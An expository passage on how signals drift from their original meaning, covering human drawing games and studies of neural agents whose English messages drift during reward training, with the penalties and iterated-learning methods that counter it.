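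Following one pair's drawings in order clearly helps an outsider. A viewer who has seen the whole chair can recognise a few strokes of it later, as Caldwell and Smith's guessers did with a reduced Tinky Winky. Outsiders who followed one pair improved as much as the players had, but were right 75 per cent of the time overall, compared with 88 per cent for the players. Players could watch each stroke appear and wait for more if they were unsure. In a second experiment, players saw only the finished drawing, and did no better than outsiders who followed the same drawings in order. An outsider may therefore need only the full history and the answers to do as well as the players.

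The viewers who saw a mixture of pairs' drawings provide better evidence about resemblance, because they could not rely on one pair's history. Hawkins and colleagues write that these viewers found the drawings increasingly difficult to understand, but the viewers' accuracy rose. Some of the rise must come from practice, which could hide a small loss of clarity. Even so, the result does not fit the idea that late drawings had become arbitrary marks.

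The second experiment, with 65 new pairs and two fixed sets of four chairs, helps to explain why. Some people painted over the parts of each chair that distinguished it from the other three, and others painted over the parts that each stroke represented. Hawkins and colleagues combined the two to measure how much each drawing concentrated on the distinctive parts. This score increased for the chairs that pairs drew repeatedly, relative to those they drew only twice. In one set, for example, a folding chair had much the same seat as the others but an unusual back and legs. A director can save effort by drawing only the back and legs.

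This kind of simplification helps an outsider who can see the same four chairs, because the remaining strokes are the ones that tell them apart. An outsider who could not see the other chairs would not know why those strokes mattered. If another chair with the same back were added to the set, the drawing could become ambiguous even though it looked just as much like the original.

An outside observer also has to recognise which part of the chair a stroke shows. The people who matched strokes to parts were shown earlier drawings from the same game, because otherwise they might not have known that a lone half-circle was the top of a backrest. A stroke can therefore represent the most distinctive part of a chair and still be hard for a newcomer to interpret. Different pairs also simplified their drawings in slightly different ways, and their drawings of the same chair became less alike over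 time.

### How long resemblance lasts

When a signal looks like what it stands for, an outsider can make a good guess from the first message. If the sender had used drawings of a house, a road and a boat instead of lanterns, the spy would not have treated all six codes as equally likely.

But an outsider may recognise what a drawing shows without knowing what the players mean by it, as with the nickname "ghost". He needs the list of possible meanings to work out that a bone means "museum". In all these experiments, the outsiders had such a list or could see the objects.

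With that help, outsiders still identified about two-thirds of the late drawings in Fay and colleagues' conference report and about half in Caldwell and Smith's study. Both results are far above chance, so the drawings as a whole kept some resemblance to what they stood for. But an average can combine drawings that nearly everyone understands, such as the bone, with drawings that almost nobody does, such as the last versions of Tinky Winky. It makes more sense to ask when each drawing loses its resemblance, and some lost it in only three rounds.

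Caldwell and Smith observed that players could usually see why a drawing fitted its meaning, especially once they had learned the answer. This makes a sign easier to remember, but it can also lead people to overestimate how much a stranger would understand. *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals* reports that people rely more on creative inference, the kind used to solve insight puzzles, for early drawings than for later ones. The change depended on how familiar the sign was, and its visual complexity and resemblance did not predict it. An outsider seeing a late drawing for the first time lacks that familiarity, so he still has to infer the meaning creatively, and from fewer lines than an early drawing would have given him.

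Fay and colleagues compare the players' drawings with Japanese kanji, many of which began as pictures. Writers simplified these characters over the centuries to write faster, and few still have their original pictorial form.

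## Artificial agents that start from English and drift

Artificial agents that start with English can drift away from it even when doing so saves them no effort. In drawing games, by contrast, a picture of a theatre loses its resemblance because the players save effort by leaving lines out. Researchers usually train the agents in two stages. A neural network first learns English from human-written text. It then plays a game with a second network, and the researchers adjust one or both networks to increase their success. An outsider who knows English can read the first messages without help, but may lose that advantage as training continues.

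### Why success does not protect English

Suppose the sexton and Revere are two such networks. Each night the troops leave by land or by sea with equal probability, and the sexton posts a notice that reads either "road" or "boat". The pair earn 1 if Revere gives the right warning and nothing otherwise. If both swap the meanings of the two words, they still earn 1 every night, but a passer-by who used to read the notices correctly is now wrong every time.

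The pair would fail if only one of them made the swap, but they can make it gradually because English has many spare words. The sexton might try "tide" for a departure by sea. In many of these experiments the receiver sees the right answer after each round, so Revere soon understands "tide" as well as "boat", which frees "boat" for another use. Many small changes can accumulate over thousands of rounds, and the pair earns no extra reward for reversing them.

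Researchers can make such changes costly by subtracting a penalty for leaving English:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the sexton's current probability of posting each notice in a given situation, and π₀ is the original English model's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, averaged over situations, and β sets its weight. Suppose the original model posts "boat" 98 per cent of the time and "road" 2 per cent when the troops go by sea, and the reverse when they go by land. A sexton who always uses the right English word has a divergence of ln(1/0.98), or 0.02 nats, and one who always swaps the two words has a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats. With β at 0.1, the English code scores 0.998 and the swapped code 0.609. With β at zero, both score 1.

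Any positive β breaks the tie, but the pair will still abandon English if a change raises their reward by more than the penalty.

This penalty detects the swap because the original model is given the same situation as the sexton. A simpler check measures only how probable the notice is as English. If "road" and "boat" are equally common words, this check gives both codes the same score, just as a spy who counts lanterns cannot tell two equally common states apart.

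### Negotiators and translators

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave an early report of drift in *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of agents that bargain. They trained networks on 5,808 conversations in which people divided up books, hats and balls, then rewarded one agent for the value of the items it got when bargaining with another. They kept the second agent fixed because updating both had led to "divergence from human language". After every four updates for reward, they also gave the learning agent one update on the human conversations.

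With these precautions, the agent stayed fairly close to human language. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that some of this increase may come from a change in bargaining strategy. People could still negotiate with the agent, but the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 77 per cent before the training for reward to 67 per cent after it. They attribute this fall mainly to harder bargaining. Lewis and colleagues give no figures for what happened when both agents learned.

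Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game in which they could measure the drift. One agent translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward is the probability that the second agent gives to the correct German caption, regardless of whether the English is good. The researchers also had correct English captions for comparison, so they scored both the English and the German with BLEU, the measure of shared words and phrases used for the photograph codes.

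| Training | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn from the reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with a reward for matching a photograph | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both learn, with both extra rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When both agents learned from the reward alone, the English score fell by more than half. The German score rose 6.1 points when the second agent adapted to unchanged English, and letting the English drift added only another 2.1.

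Many drifted messages were ungrammatical and repeated words. Some words also changed meaning. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference had "child". One message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent translated it correctly into German as a child sitting on a rock. "Punk" was never paired with "child" in the training data, so the agents must have acquired this use during the game.

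The fluency reward is the simpler kind of check, which ignores the situation. It still recovered much of the English score, partly because drifted messages are often not English. It may also discourage some changes of meaning, since "child" is probably much more common than "punk" in ordinary text. But Lee and colleagues still saw a few such changes with the fluency reward. To keep the meaning from changing, they added a reward based on how well a separate network could match the message to the photograph that the caption described. They saw no examples like "punk" with both rewards. When the fluency model had learned from photo captions instead of encyclopedia articles, the English score reached 26.2, nearly as high as before the game.

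Both extra rewards also improved the German, so the code that the agents drifted to without them was not the best one available for the game.

### What the partner understands and people do not

BLEU does not measure whether a person could use a message. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested that with human readers. Their speaker saw two similar cartoon scenes, often with characters called Mike and Jenny, and described one of them. The listener had to pick the scene described, so guessing would succeed half the time.

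They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- In structural drift, messages lose their grammar, as in "it is camping camping".
- In semantic drift, words change their meaning. One speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- In pragmatic drift, the partner interprets a message differently from a human reader. The message may be grammatical and true.

To detect the first kind, they measured how probable a message was as English, and for the second, how probable it was as a description of the target scene. For the third, they compared the accuracy of the speaker's own partner with that of people. These are the results for the harder pairs of scenes:

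| How the speaker learned | Its partner's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, without any English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for leaving English | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, with a low weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Reward only for choosing among captions from a fixed model | 92% | 81% |
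| The same, using a model of how the listener will respond | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that invented its code without starting from English did best with its partner, but people could only guess what its messages meant. Among the speakers that started from captions, training for reward raised the partner's accuracy from 77 to 82 per cent but lowered people's from 78 to 62. The penalty recovered seven of those 16 points. Each human score is based on 400 answers, so differences of less than about six points may be due to chance.

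In the last two rows, a fixed captioning model proposed 20 descriptions, and the reward affected only which one the speaker chose. This mostly prevented the loss of grammar, and people understood these speakers best. But the first of the two was still 11 points clearer to its partner than to people.

Lazaridou and colleagues then removed the other two kinds of drift by having the speaker choose from captions that people had written for the target scene. When only the method of choosing could change, human listeners scored 92 per cent and the speaker's partner scored 88. When both agents could also change how they processed the pictures, the partner rose to 96 per cent and people fell to 88. Chance might explain the small fall in people's accuracy, but the gap between the two listeners shifted by 12 points in the partner's favour.

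In one round, the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it meant, but the partner picked the right one. The pair may have come to use the phrase for a yellow hat, or for a property of the image unrelated to hats, such as brightness.

### Good English that does not tell a reader enough

This can happen despite a penalty, as in a version of the notice board where the sexton may write only about the church. The original English model would post "the bell is old" and "the steeple is tall" equally often, whatever the troops were doing. The sexton and Revere come to use the first notice for land and the second for sea. Every notice is grammatical and true, and Revere always gives the right warning, but a passer-by learns nothing about the troops.

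The divergence from the original model is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 3.91 for swapping "road" and "boat". The sexton still gives notices he might have given anyway, and only their timing has changed. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, while the pair's success rises from 50 per cent to 100. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also make it hard for the agents to learn anything useful from the game.

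Such a message can also mislead a reader, because people expect a speaker to mention what distinguishes the target. Someone who reads "Mike has a hat" may choose the scene where the hat is easier to notice, which could be the wrong one. Checking that the caption is grammatical and true of the target would not reveal the problem. The reader has to know how this speaker chooses among true descriptions.

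Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, provide a way to separate what a message contains from what a particular partner gets out of it. In a game where the listener has to reconstruct what the speaker saw, they prove that the agents' loss is the sum of two terms:

loss = H(X | M) + average KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The first term is the uncertainty about the state X that remains after an ideal reader, who knows exactly how the speaker uses each message, sees the message M. It is zero if every message stands for only one state. The second term compares the ideal reader's beliefs, ρ*, with the actual listener's beliefs, ρ. Rita and colleagues call the first term the information loss and the second the co-adaptation loss.

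The information loss for the swapped notices is zero. If Revere gives the correct state a probability of 90 per cent, his co-adaptation loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. We can calculate the passer-by's loss the same way, using his beliefs instead of Revere's. If he reads the words as the original model used them, he gives the correct state a probability of 2 per cent and loses 3.91 nats. For the notices about the church, he has no reason to favour either state and loses 0.69 nats. In both cases the message is enough to identify the state, and his entire loss comes from not knowing how the sexton uses it.

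To estimate the two terms, the researchers freeze the speaker and train a new listener on its messages from scratch. Whatever the new listener cannot learn counts as information loss, and the rest of the original partner's loss counts as co-adaptation loss. The new listener trains on messages paired with the correct states, like a spy who can see both the belfry and the army. It could therefore learn what "Mike has a hat" had come to mean, which an observer who saw only the messages could not do.

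### Fresh learners and other partners

Rita and colleagues found that agents in the usual setup adapt too closely to each other on their training examples, and then understand each other less well on new ones. When the researchers limited this, in part by restarting the listener from scratch after each change to the speaker, the codes became more compositional and worked better for new objects. However, these agents did not start from English. A listener with no English would learn "boat" for land as easily as "boat" for sea, so fresh listeners alone cannot preserve the original meanings.

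The learners in Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, do start from English. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current sender, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Let the teacher play the game for a while with a copy of the receiver, with both learning from the reward.
3. Train the student to imitate the teacher's messages for a limited number of steps.
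4. Let the student's receiver adjust to the student's new messages.

The student did not play the latest games and has too little time to copy every peculiarity the teacher acquired in them. It tends to pick up the regular patterns first. After imitation, the student's messages were more probable as English than the teacher's in most rounds.

In the French, English and German game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Lu and colleagues used a procedure that repeatedly interrupted the drift, and raised the German score by 12.6 points with no loss of English. When they stopped the procedure partway and went back to ordinary training, the English score soon began to drop sharply, so the student had stayed close to English only because of the repeated interruptions.

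Another option is to keep training the agents on human examples while they play, as Lewis's team had done. In the same game, the English drifted when the examples had a low weight. A higher weight prevented the drift and could keep the English slightly closer to the reference than the student's was, but the German improved by up to 3.6 points less than with the student method. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that this option can also collapse late in training, while students that only imitate teachers get worse at predicting human text. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

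Changing partners penalises drift in a different way. If Revere is away one night in five and an English speaker replaces him, the swapped words fail on those nights and the pair's success drops to 80 per cent. The drawing groups that often met other teams had a similar reason to keep their pictures recognisable. But if all the partners learn together for long enough, they could adopt the swap as a group, so changing partners prevents it only if at least some of them keep reading the messages as ordinary English.

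Lazaridou's team tested an extreme version, in which the speaker's only partner was a listener that had learned from human captions and no longer changed. Using this listener instead of one that learned alongside the speaker raised people's accuracy from 69 to 75 per cent for the speaker with the penalty, and from 81 to 86 for the first of the two speakers that chose among captions. Accuracy changed little for the second, and fell from 71 to 68 for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together. These changes are small, but the larger ones are in the expected direction.

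### Language models that learn to shorten

Large language models have learned far more English than these earlier agents, but they do not naturally develop nicknames as people do. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to do so without human conversations to copy. Their speaker was based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which can process images. It played repeated reference games with a listener model, using four photographs or four tangrams at a time.

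In each round, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener guessed from each one. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had led to a wrong guess. They tested the trained speaker with human listeners, who saw the same images come up five times:

| Change over the game | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
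| Length of messages | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Listeners' success | up about 15% | up 27% |
| Listeners' response by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

People therefore understood the messages better as the messages became shorter. The speaker mostly reused words from its earlier descriptions and dropped function words sooner than nouns, verbs and adjectives, much as human speakers do. In one game it stopped mentioning kites because they did not distinguish the target from another photograph.

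The training had to reward both success and short messages. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages became 7 per cent longer during the game. When the researchers rewarded only short messages, a simulated listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

The speaker had little room to change what words meant, even under pressure to be brief. The listener was trained on human descriptions, and Vaduguru and colleagues did not update its weights during the simulated games, so a description that relied on a new meaning for "kite" would usually have led to a wrong guess. The listener could see the earlier rounds, however, so the speaker could still rely on their shared history. This listener was similar to the fixed partner in the cartoon game, and it probably made the results easier for people to understand.

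The human listeners had also seen the earlier rounds and learned the right answers. Vaduguru's team did not show the late messages to listeners who had not seen those rounds, so their results do not measure how well an outsider would do. Outsiders were much less accurate than the players at interpreting nicknames coined by humans, even though both groups knew English.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used human examples instead of simulated games. They searched 2,000 television scripts for cases where a character mentions something again in fewer words, and trained two small models to prefer the shorter phrase on later mentions. The models then played a game where they had to describe everyday items without naming them. A description of a waterbed might go from "the mattress that is filled with liquid" to "the liquid-filled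 mattress".

Over six rounds, messages became 26 per cent shorter for one model (from 42 characters to 31) and 14 per cent shorter for the other (from 48 to 42), and accuracy improved. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, excluding about a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they had misunderstood the task. Four models from 2024 without the extra training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient and often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Asking them to be brief or showing them examples did not help much. Newer models may behave differently.

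The listener in these games was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Hua and colleagues found in a pilot study that such a listener performs about as well as people do, but they did not test whether people understood the trained models' messages. An outsider who knows English and can see the four items should have little trouble with phrases like "the liquid-filled mattress". A speaker whose messages shrank to 17 characters would give the outsider less information.
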